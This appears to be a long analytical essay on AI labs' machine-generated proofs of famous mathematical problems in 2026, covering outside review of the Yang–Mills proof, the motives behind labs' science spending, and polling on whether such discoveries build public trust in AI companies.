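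By then mathematicians were pressing the physicists checking the proof to publish. The committee planned to release the Lean files first and 1,147 further pages later, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The mathematicians' complaint was understandable, since the public had heard that the problem was half solved but specialists had nothing to read.

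The committee then reported that the proof in the first submission was correct. But the check had exposed two faults, which Douglas and colleagues described in their fourth statement, on 25 November.

The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. As an extreme example, a Lean proof that some quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the usual axioms would be correct but nearly useless, because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them. The formal statement has to include enough of what is special about Yang–Mills to exclude such theories. Lean could not have detected the weakness in OpenAI's theorem, because the theorem was correct. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

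The second fault was that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. On 6 October, about three weeks before it announced this result, the company had promised better citations, and it knew that experts would examine this proof.

The committee saw the two faults as a good argument for holding such material for "a short, fixed period", so that the proof and an explanation of what it proves can appear together. It compared this delay to arXiv's, where moderators look at papers for a few days before posting them. It also wanted a policy it could apply to anyone, not only OpenAI.

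Yet the committee gave up the hold on the same day. It reasoned that the group that applies such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should first discuss it openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, the committee will release whatever it receives. It published all of OpenAI's remaining material that day, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew about.

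Both decisions were defensible, but the order of events caused the trouble. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October and the last of the material came out on 25 November, so for up to 30 days the company had the publicity while its critics lacked part of the evidence. If it had stayed silent until the committee finished, nobody would have had much reason to complain about the wait. Reviewers cannot arrange that alone, because the lab decides when it talks to the press.

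### What a lab loses by ignoring the rules

A company has a reason not to stay silent. Suppose that on each day a lab waits, there is a chance *h* that a rival announces the same result first. The chance of losing the race during a wait of *t* days is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If *h* is 1 percent, waiting a week to announce a result carries a 7 percent risk, and waiting a month carries a 26 percent risk. Few companies will accept that risk out of courtesy, and it grows as more labs work on the same famous problems.

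A hold would harm labs much less if it protected their priority. A lab could deposit its proof with the reviewers and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but the lab can later show that it had that file on that date. Galileo and Robert Hooke did much the same when they announced discoveries as anagrams and unscrambled them later. A lab could abuse this by publishing fingerprints and never releasing the proofs, so the deposit should lapse if the lab doesn't publish the proof within a month or so. None of the groups has proposed this, but it would remove the main commercial objection to the committee's idea.

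The outside check is already the strongest of the measures because it gives a lab something it wants. OpenAI went to Gross's committee unprompted. A statement from five well-known physicists that the proof is sound helps the company more than its own blog post does, but the check also let those physicists tell everyone about the missing citations. No other rule has publicly penalized bad attribution in this way. The check affects only labs that volunteer for it, though, and a company with a weaker proof might not. Choosing the reviewers is also awkward, because anyone expert enough to notice missing references has probably worked in the field, as Jaffe has for decades, and may be among the people the lab should have cited.

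Nothing similar makes labs follow the request to stop testing on closed models. OpenAI turned it down within a week and faced criticism but no penalty. A lab that stopped alone would leave the famous problems to its competitors, so the request could work only if all the leading labs agreed to it together, and the Advisory Group cannot make them agree. The funding rules also depend on goodwill, since OpenAI decides how much to give and to whom. Its gift to the Simons Foundation, an established funder of mathematics, is closer to what the group wanted than workshops the company runs itself.

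Rules on disclosing prompts, costs and failures are partly enforceable. Nobody can force a lab to publish its failures, but once one lab does, customers and reporters can ask a rival for the same information, and a refusal looks bad.

Mathematicians have most control over their own rewards. In October the Harvard Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. They concluded in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) that the profession will have to stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially where an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. They want hiring committees to credit people who turn a machine's proof into readable mathematics, and to value independent proofs and partial progress even when an AI has obtained the same results.

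This would make the race among people less intense. In the simple model of two teams competing for credit worth *V*, each spends (2*s* − 1)*V*/4, where *s* is the winner's share. If committees moved the split from 90/10 to 60/40, spending would fall by three quarters, from 0.2*V* to 0.05*V*. A companion proposal, that papers should cite whichever account of a result helps the reader most, would send many citations to explainers such as Lei and Ren instead of to the lab. The effect on labs would be weaker, because their *V* comes largely from customers, investors and newspapers, who will still care who was first.

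AHM's boycott would withhold help that AI labs need. OpenAI's model can prove theorems without outside mathematicians, but the company still wants them to join its staff, test its models and vouch for its results. If enough respected mathematicians refused, its announcements would be less convincing. But those who refused would mostly be the strictest judges. If Gross's committee had declined on principle, OpenAI could have published the Yang–Mills proof with the weaker theorem and the thin citations, and outsiders would have had to find both faults on their own.

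Any system of outside review will also run short of reviewers. Five experts took about a month to review the first Yang–Mills submission and had further material waiting. Nobody could review 722 papers that thoroughly, and the number of AI proofs is growing. Committees can examine perhaps a few dozen major results a year if a professional society recruits for them. For the rest, the Advisory Group's challenge files are the most practical safeguard, because a specialist can read a one-page statement in an afternoon. This would catch a theorem that is too weak, but finding a missing citation still takes somebody who knows the literature.

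## Does scientific prestige change where AI labs invest?

The number of AI-made proofs that reviewers have to check depends on how much computing and staff labs put into science. A lab may invest in science for prestige, the standing it gains when outsiders admire its findings. It may also do so to improve its models, to earn money from the results, or because it believes discoveries benefit humanity. Each motive should lead to different choices.

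| Motive | Problems a lab should choose | What it should do after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Famous ones, especially if a rival is close | Announce it at once and move to the next famous problem |
| Training value | Any whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs and software | Use the attempts to improve the model |
| Revenue | Ones with paying customers, such as drugs and materials | Patent the result or keep it secret, and spend more |
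| Mission | Useful ones, even if they are obscure and unprofitable | Share the result and continue with what is still unsolved |

A lab's motives for funding science often favour the same project. A Lean proof of a famous theorem brings publicity and also tests the model, so it is hard to tell why the lab paid for it. Cases where the motives favour different projects are more useful. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI publishes a science budget, and the headline figures in Anthropic's share filing cover the whole company, so the best evidence available is what the labs have done with their staff, their computing and the money they raised.

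### AlphaFold after the Nobel Prize

Google DeepMind built its reputation on "grand challenges", with a separate team for each. Protein folding suited this approach because the field already had a public test called CASP, a competition in which researchers predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 dominated it in 2020. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, says in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind chose a problem where it could show the world and itself "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

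In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Most of the researchers now work on other projects and almost a quarter have left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. "They did it," Moult said of DeepMind. "What's the next mission?" Biologists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. A lab motivated only by its mission might have kept the team on those problems.

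Prestige could explain why DeepMind moved the AlphaFold team to the next grand challenge, but not why it gave up the approach that had won a Nobel Prize. Some of the staff went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, while others joined projects built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. DeepMind now wants Gemini-based systems that can assist scientists in many fields. The Next Web quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, as saying, "The strategy has evolved." By the time of the move, outside researchers had reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold, and DeepMind has kept the free database online.

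Revenue explains more than prestige does about what happened to AlphaFold itself. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company, became less open as the science got closer to a product. DeepMind gave away both AlphaFold 2's code and its predictions. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how drugs attach to proteins, without the code. It released the code for academic use six months later, after scientists protested. Isomorphic Labs keeps the latest system built on this work private.

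### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021. It has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026): $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. Alphabet invested again in the last round. The total is by far the largest known sum behind science at any of the three labs, though the company has not yet spent most of it.

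The results so far are modest. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune disease, but it has not yet begun clinical trials in patients. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to start them by the end of that year.

Alphabet has therefore backed this work for five years without producing a medicine or gaining much public recognition, and it committed more to it as the schedule slipped. A lab seeking prestige would probably have looked for something quicker. Revenue is the obvious motive, but mission may matter too, at least to Hassabis, who gave up running DeepMind in August 2026 and told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic.

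Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports Dean saying that working outside a public company left room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing. Dean's explanation suggests Google had limited patience for science without a commercial return, though founders usually describe their new companies in flattering terms.

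### OpenAI broke up its science team and then became famous for science

OpenAI set up a division for science, OpenAI for Science, in autumn 2025 under Kevin Weil, previously its product chief. The division's main product was Prism, a free workspace for writing scientific papers with GPT-5.2, launched on 27 January 2026. Weil left on 17 April. OpenAI split the division among other research teams and moved Prism and its staff to Codex, its coding product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. In a notice on *Introducing Prism* (2026), OpenAI tells users to export their files before the service closes on 1 January 2027.

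Prism was useful to scientists but brought in little fame or money, so its closure is evidence against mission being a strong motive. However, OpenAI may believe that one general application will serve scientists better than a separate tool. It has also offered 200,000 researchers free access to its best models, according to its announcements page, *Science*. The offer supports the stated mission and also teaches researchers to use OpenAI's products.

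Less than five months after the division broke up, OpenAI had its greatest scientific success, the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI began the September run that led to the proof after hearing a rumour of a rival's success, and the run is the clearest case of prestige directing a lab's computing. The training motive explains why OpenAI would test a model on hard mathematics. It even explains some interest in the rumour, since a problem known to be within reach is a better test. But it does not explain the hurry, because the test would have been just as informative in October, whereas OpenAI could not have been first if somebody else had already published.

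The run cost about $15 million at public prices, which is cheap by industry standards. Weil's next company, Warp Sciences, raised 14 times as much to automate a single step of drug development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). A lab can pursue worldwide fame at that price without visibly changing its budget.

OpenAI kept working on the Millennium Prize problems. Later in September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was near a second solution, and in October it announced its Yang–Mills proof. The training motive better fits its October release of 722 papers, which came from about 4,000 problems, most of them unknown outside their fields. A company that wanted only publicity would not have needed so many obscure results, though the total also attracted publicity.

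Michael Harris, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the industry is committing "extraordinary resources" to mechanical proof because it sees this as a route to general reasoning. The fields where AI has advanced fastest fit that view. Weil said in October that the leading models were changing software engineering and mathematics but not yet drug chemistry, which depends on experiments whose data the models have not seen. He has an interest in saying so, since Warp plans to collect that data. A computer can check a program or a proof in minutes, while a chemist needs a laboratory to check a molecule. The difference in progress may reflect how hard each field is for a model more than how much the labs invested in it.

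### Anthropic's medicine and mathematics

Anthropic's science spending tends to focus on customers. In May 2025 it began giving researchers free credits for its models, mostly for biology, and that October it launched a version of Claude for life-science companies. In April 2026 it paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, according to The Executive Brief's *John Jumper exits Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs its life-science work, wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude.

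This is a revenue plan. Anthropic's own drug programmes for rare childhood diseases look like better evidence that it is acting on its mission, but they could also be profitable, because drugs for rare diseases can sell at very high prices and US law gives them extra years without competition. The motive would be clearer if the company kept funding a programme after it proved unprofitable.

The influence of prestige is easier to see in mathematics. Anthropic had Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis months before Alpöge and Claude proved it. A lab interested only in training could have used obscure problems. But by Alpöge's account he chose the direction of the November proof himself, and a mathematician would want to prove the Riemann hypothesis without an employer's encouragement. Ambitious scientists bring their own desire for credit to the labs that hire them, and that desire can influence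 how a lab uses some of its computing even when its managers have other priorities.

Those priorities appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It gives the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which is 2,000 times the price of Coefficient Bio.

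### What science did and did not push aside

If prestige were leading AI labs to put large resources into science, other work should have received less. Coding products are the obvious candidate because they compete for the same computing and many of the same engineers.

Google fell behind in coding, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates in 2026. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, and none of them blamed spending on science. One of them said in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

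Staff mostly moved from science to coding. OpenAI sent the Prism team to its coding product. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes, was working on Google's coding tools before he left for Anthropic in June, according to Tech Defused. Coding revenue explains why. In February 2026 Anthropic put sales of Claude Code, its coding tool, at more than $2.5 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic's largest known purchase in biology cost about two months of Claude Code sales. No lab has published what it spends on coding and on science, so the two can't be compared directly.

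Publication has become more restricted, but for commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months so that competitors could not use them. A lab that cared mainly about scientific credit would not do this, since a researcher can lose priority during a six-month delay. The restriction covered the methods behind the company's products, not its discoveries in other sciences. OpenAI similarly published its Navier–Stokes theorem but kept the model private.

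Research on safety is harder to judge. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations in July 2026 as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

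Science is unlikely to have caused either change. OpenAI had dissolved its science division three months earlier, and in November it broke up its robotics team as its general-purpose models began to control robots, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The company seems to have been merging specialists of every kind into fewer, larger groups. Complaints about resources for safety also predate the scientific successes. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of a team working on how to control very capable AI, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". The September run used computing that safety researchers could have used, as did every other project at the company.

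### Does fame attract staff and investors?

DeepMind now adds about two researchers or advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12, according to figures from the talent-data company Zeki that Fortune (2026) published in August. The ratio has fallen even though two of DeepMind's leaders won a Nobel Prize in 2024, which should make it the lab best able to use scientific fame to recruit. Of those who left in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

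Anthropic added 22 people for each one it lost in 2025, against 5.7 at OpenAI. It had not yet produced its famous theorems, so they cannot have been the attraction. Its growth, its reputation for safety and the chance to own shares before it went public are more likely explanations. Employees told Nolan that colleagues hoped to get rich by moving to labs that had not yet gone public. They also mentioned burnout and frustration at being behind.

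Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's tighter publication rules made it less attractive to scientists. The two changes did happen at about the same time, and the explanation fits Scott Stern's finding that biologists accept lower pay for more freedom to do science. But at least 39 percent of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep the methods behind their best models secret, so freedom to publish was probably not these researchers' main concern.

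The fame of individual scientists may still matter. Two core members of the AlphaFold team, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic. A well-known scientist can bring colleagues, and employing one gives a company credibility with the drug makers it wants to sell to.

Investors are more influenced by scientific reputation. Isomorphic relied on Alphabet until March 2025, when it raised its first outside money, five months after the Nobel announcement. Few young drug companies could raise billions without a clinical trial, and the link to AlphaFold surely helped. But the prize cannot explain why the third round was eight times the size of the first, because it was announced before both. By November 2026, Isomorphic had better preclinical results, and investors were putting far more money into all kinds of AI.

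The enthusiasm extended to people with no famous discovery. According to *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026), Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks in July to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug start-up that had neither a name nor a product. Experience at a leading lab seems to be enough to attract investors.

Anthropic is an even clearer case. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by its filing on 26 October and still had $131 billion of it. Alpöge didn't announce the Riemann proof until 20 November, so the proof played no part in raising that money. The August result on the zeta function may have helped a little. The proof could help Anthropic sell its shares to the public, but measuring that would require separating its effect from everything else that affects the price.

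### If the discoveries are only advertising

One could conclude from this that prestige hardly affects where labs invest. On this view, labs would build the same models without it because customers pay for coding and office work. Proofs of famous theorems would be advertisements that cost a few million dollars.

This is probably right about the total amount that labs invest. But prestige can still affect science, because a small reward can decide which problems a lab works on with the computing it has set aside for discovery. Suppose a lab has $10 million for hard problems and 100 suitable ones to choose from, each costing $1 million. Working on any of them improves the model in a way worth $3 million. Ten of the problems are famous, and solving one of those brings another $0.5 million in publicity.

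The lab will choose the ten famous problems. If the publicity were worth nothing, the lab would still spend the $10 million, but it would have no reason to prefer any problem over the others, and a random choice would include only one famous problem on average. Publicity therefore changes nine of the ten choices on average, although it makes up only a seventh of each famous problem's value.

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's behaviour in September looks similar. Mathematics is useful for training, which can explain why OpenAI had agents ready to work on theorems, but the fame of the Millennium problems determined which theorems they tried. Because of that choice, Buckmaster and Alpöge also lost the weeks they had wanted to spend making their proofs readable.

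The effect should weaken as proofs get cheaper. In the example, if a lab could afford all 100 problems, publicity would influence only the order in which it tried them. OpenAI came close to this in October, when it could afford to try thousands of problems. Fame will still influence which problems a lab chooses among those that need thousands of agents, and which results its staff take the time to explain.

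Prestige may also matter more outside mathematics, where experiments keep costs high. A lab that wants recognition needs a problem with a clear endpoint, as DeepMind had with CASP. AlphaFold left open how to predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein, a problem that has customers and that Isomorphic is working on privately. It also left open how to predict the way a protein changes shape as it works. That problem has no comparable prize and fewer obvious buyers, so a lab is less likely to take it on unless somebody there thinks it important enough to fund anyway.

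## Do discoveries win AI companies public trust?

AI labs want the admiration of the public and officials as well as customers and recruits, because they need the public and officials to let them carry on. Two days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that the labs were worried about public dislike of AI and unsure how to showcase its benefits. Proving a famous theorem or discovering a new medicine might seem to solve that problem.

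### Three reasons to accept an organization

An organization has legitimacy when the public or officials believe that its activities are proper and deserve to continue. In "Managing Legitimacy" (1995), the American sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds by why people hold that belief. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from usefulness, as when patients accept a drug company because they need its drugs. Moral legitimacy comes from judging that the organization is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy comes from habit, when people take an organization for granted and can hardly imagine life without it.

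A discovery can give a company pragmatic legitimacy, but only among people who benefit from it. A cure would earn it from patients and their families, but most people can't use a proof about fluids. A discovery can also bring moral legitimacy, since many people think that adding to knowledge is good in itself. But Suchman separates moral judgments about an organization's results from those about its procedures, so people can approve of a lab for solving a problem and still disapprove of how it treated other researchers. A theorem adds little to cognitive legitimacy, which depends on everyday use.

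Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued in "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (1995) that people trust those they believe to be able, well-intentioned and honest. A discovery is strong evidence of a lab's ability but weak evidence of its good intentions or honesty. People who already doubt a lab's intentions may trust it less as its ability grows.

| Audience | What a discovery can offer | What may count against the lab |
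|---|---|---|
| General public | Hope of cures, and a sign that AI is good for something | Fear for jobs, and having no say over the companies |
| Scientists in the field | New results and tools | Missing citations, lost priority and proofs that nobody can read |
| Investors | Evidence of technical strength | Cost, if no product follows |
| Officials | National prestige, and a benefit to point to | Evidence that the models are powerful enough to need rules |

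### What people think of AI

Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan American polling organization, has repeatedly asked US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited or more concerned. It asked 3,488 people between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
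|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's release, so opinion can change quickly, but it has hardly changed since. The two Nobel Prizes for AI work came in October 2024, between the fourth and fifth surveys, and the share of excited people went from 11 to 10 percent, which is within sampling error. Few people follow the Nobel Prizes closely, so this is a weak test, but it gives no sign that scientific honours improve public opinion of AI.

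People are much warmer towards AI in medical research than at the doctor's surgery. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 66 percent of adults wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines. In the June 2026 survey, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). About half thought AI would worsen relations between patients and doctors. Even so, more of the US public expected AI to be good for medical care (44 percent) than for jobs (23 percent) or the economy (21 percent), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Among AI experts, 84 percent were positive about its effect on medical care.

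People can hope for cures from AI without trusting the companies that promise them. In November and December 2025, Anthropic had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans, and 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. More than 70 percent wanted the government to have a role in regulating AI. The low figure for AI companies is easier to believe because Anthropic has no obvious interest in publishing it about its own industry.

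Polls by Gallup and Bentley University are more encouraging for business. The share of Americans who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. The question covers every business that uses AI, so the rise may reflect familiarity with chatbots at work more than any opinion of the labs. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent still wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if those rules slowed development.

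### Expecting discoveries

The labs' staff expect AI to make great discoveries sooner than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from August 2026 in which Anthropic asked when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional. Among responding staff, 91 percent said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

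Park (2026) describes the methods in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed summary on a Korean programming forum. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August, using an online panel that people choose to join. It asked half of them about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff between 9 and 12 August. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did so on each question. The analysis leaves them out, so the 39 percent is a share of those with an opinion. Staff could skip a question but not answer "don't know".

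The comparison suggests that many people have yet to hear, or believe, what the labs think is coming. Showing the public more discoveries may not be enough to win their trust, because an announcement that convinces people AI can outdo a Fields medallist may also convince them that it can do their job. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong among staff and the public. Pew found in June 2026 that 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024.

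### Did the results of autumn 2026 change anything?

One poll, by Morning Consult, repeated the August questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, starting nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The answer about Nobel-level discoveries changed most, rising from 39 to 44 percent. If half the September sample was asked about 2030, as in August, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than two or three points.

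So the public probably raised its estimate of what AI will be able to do. The timing suggests that the mathematics contributed, though other AI news reached people in the same weeks. But the question was about ability, so we can't infer from the rise whether people trust OpenAI more.

Published polls don't show whether these discoveries won AI companies public trust, because no poll on trust in the labs covers the period after the Yang–Mills announcement in October or the Riemann proof in November. Pew's latest readings date from June, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,320 adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July. Of those adults, 1,241 had also taken part in February and March, so Annenberg could measure how individuals' views changed by questioning them again. Anthropic also plans to repeat its large survey, which could detect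 a shift of about one percentage point in the share of people who trust AI companies (15 percent).

### Experiments on scientific benefits

Even a perfectly timed poll could not separate the effect of a theorem from the effect of other news. An experiment could, by showing a discovery to randomly chosen people and then asking everyone, including those who weren't shown it, the same questions. There seems to be no published experiment that does this with a real AI discovery and measures trust in the company behind it or support for regulating that company, so there is no effect size to report, only related studies.

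Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. Some were about catastrophic risks, some about immediate harms and some about benefits. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms. The experiments measured concern about risks, so they don't show whether the headlines about benefits helped AI companies.

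Studies of older technologies suggest that learning about a technology's benefits can change minds, though unevenly. Jayson Lusk and colleagues (2004) held auctions in the United States, England and France, in which people stated how much they would need to be paid to eat a genetically modified food. Those who read about its benefits to health, the environment or poor countries generally asked for less, but the effect depended on the place, the kind of benefit and people's earlier attitudes. But Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) found that Americans with different cultural outlooks disagreed more about nanotechnology after they were given a balanced account of its risks and benefits.

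The missing experiment would be cheap. Suppose 15 percent of people trust AI companies and a researcher wants a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a rise to 20 percent. With the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.15 · 0.85 + 0.20 · 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 900 people.

A study could split 2,700 people into three groups that read about a theorem, a medicine or something unrelated. It would also be worth adding a fourth group that reads about both the theorem and the dispute over credit, since many people heard about Navier–Stokes that way.

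The drug industry is a rough test case. In 2019, 27 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a positive view of it. Within two years, drug companies had developed Covid-19 vaccines that went on to save millions of lives, yet in 2023 only 18 percent had a positive view. High prices and the political fight over vaccination surely mattered, and opinion might have been worse without the vaccines. But if the vaccines didn't secure a good reputation for drug companies, a proof about prime numbers is unlikely to secure one for an AI lab.

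### What corporate gifts buy

Companies can also seek approval by giving money away. The best evidence on what they get in return comes from US federal regulation. Before an agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments, which both companies and non-profits send. Officials may treat a non-profit's comment as independent, especially if they don't know who funds the group.

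In "Hall of Mirrors" (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented alongside it, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the company's comments more closely.

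All of this can happen without bribery. A company may fund groups that already agree with it, and the money may only help them speak up. The agency is misled either way, because it hears what seem to be several separate opinions.

"Tax-Exempt Lobbying" (2020), an earlier paper by largely the same team, found that a company's grants to charities in a congressional district rose when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. The researchers estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is 2.5 times the annual contributions of companies' political action committees, which fund candidates, and 35 percent of spending on federal lobbying. By this estimate, most corporate giving has other motives, so a gift is not suspect just because a company made it.

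### The labs' gifts to science

The Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort on 15 October to help mathematicians cope with the rise of AI. The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic are jointly providing the $15 million in money and resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contributing $5 million and that the foundation will choose the recipients from proposals. Anthropic is also contributing $5 million, including computing and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026).

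Reporters treated OpenAI's gift as a response to criticism. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) made the connection in its headline, and Stenlund (2026), in *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker*, linked the gift to the anger over Navier–Stokes. That reading is plausible but incomplete, because OpenAI was also doing what the Advisory Group had asked labs to do two weeks earlier, which was to pay for human understanding of their proofs.

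The $15 million is modest for OpenAI, less than the Navier–Stokes run would have cost at the company's public prices, but it is more substantial for mathematics. If all of it were cash for reading the 719 papers left in OpenAI's October release, each paper would get about $21,000, perhaps enough for a month or more of an expert's time.

Bertrand's findings apply only partly to this gift. Her team studied grants that outsiders could hardly trace, while the labs announced theirs and gave through an intermediary, the Simons Foundation. A mathematician who wins a grant may not feel indebted to OpenAI. But the effort is also meant to help researchers develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results, so the labs are helping to pay for work on the standards by which others will judge them. Free models and computing tie researchers to the labs more closely than cash does, because a research group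 that builds its work around them will want to keep its access.

Evidence from medicine gives some reason to be cautious about research that companies fund. A 2017 Cochrane review, pooling many earlier studies, found that research on drugs and medical devices was 34 percent more likely to reach conclusions favourable to a product when its manufacturer had paid for it. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a sponsor has less room to influence that than questions requiring mathematicians' judgment, such as how original a result is or how much of the credit belongs to earlier work.

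The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, has promised far more, committing $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to limit the technology's risks. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would pay this out. Its first grants, in December 2025, went to 208 organizations for work such as job training and mental health support for veterans. They averaged about $195,000 and totaled 0.16 percent of the pledge.

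Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the foundation's stake in OpenAI at roughly $130 billion. The foundation's ability to pay what it has pledged depends largely on what the company is worth. A medical researcher who hopes for one of its grants therefore has a small interest in OpenAI's success, and perhaps in how strictly governments regulate it, even if the foundation never asks for anything in return. As a simple precaution, anyone who comments on an AI rule could state what money, computing or free access they have received from AI labs.

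Gifts can also backfire. In 1990, Blake Ashforth and Barrie Gibbs described a "self-promoter's paradox", in which the organizations that try hardest to prove their legitimacy are often those whose legitimacy people already doubt, so the effort makes people suspicious. Mathematicians who were angry with OpenAI had reason to see the gift as such an effort.

### Why one announcement divides its audiences

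The Navier–Stokes proof impressed many people who will never read it, but nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed the Fields medallists' protest. The signatures don't show how mathematicians as a whole feel, nobody measured their trust in OpenAI before September, and some remain enthusiastic. Still, a protest of that size in a small profession is much better evidence of lost trust than any poll result is of trust gained.

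Suchman's distinction between results and procedures explains much of the split. A newspaper reader learns that a machine has solved a problem people had failed to solve for generations, and judges that result. A mathematician in the field also notices whose names the announcement left out and asks how the lab came to choose that problem that week. Most readers cannot see these failures of procedure unless somebody points them out.

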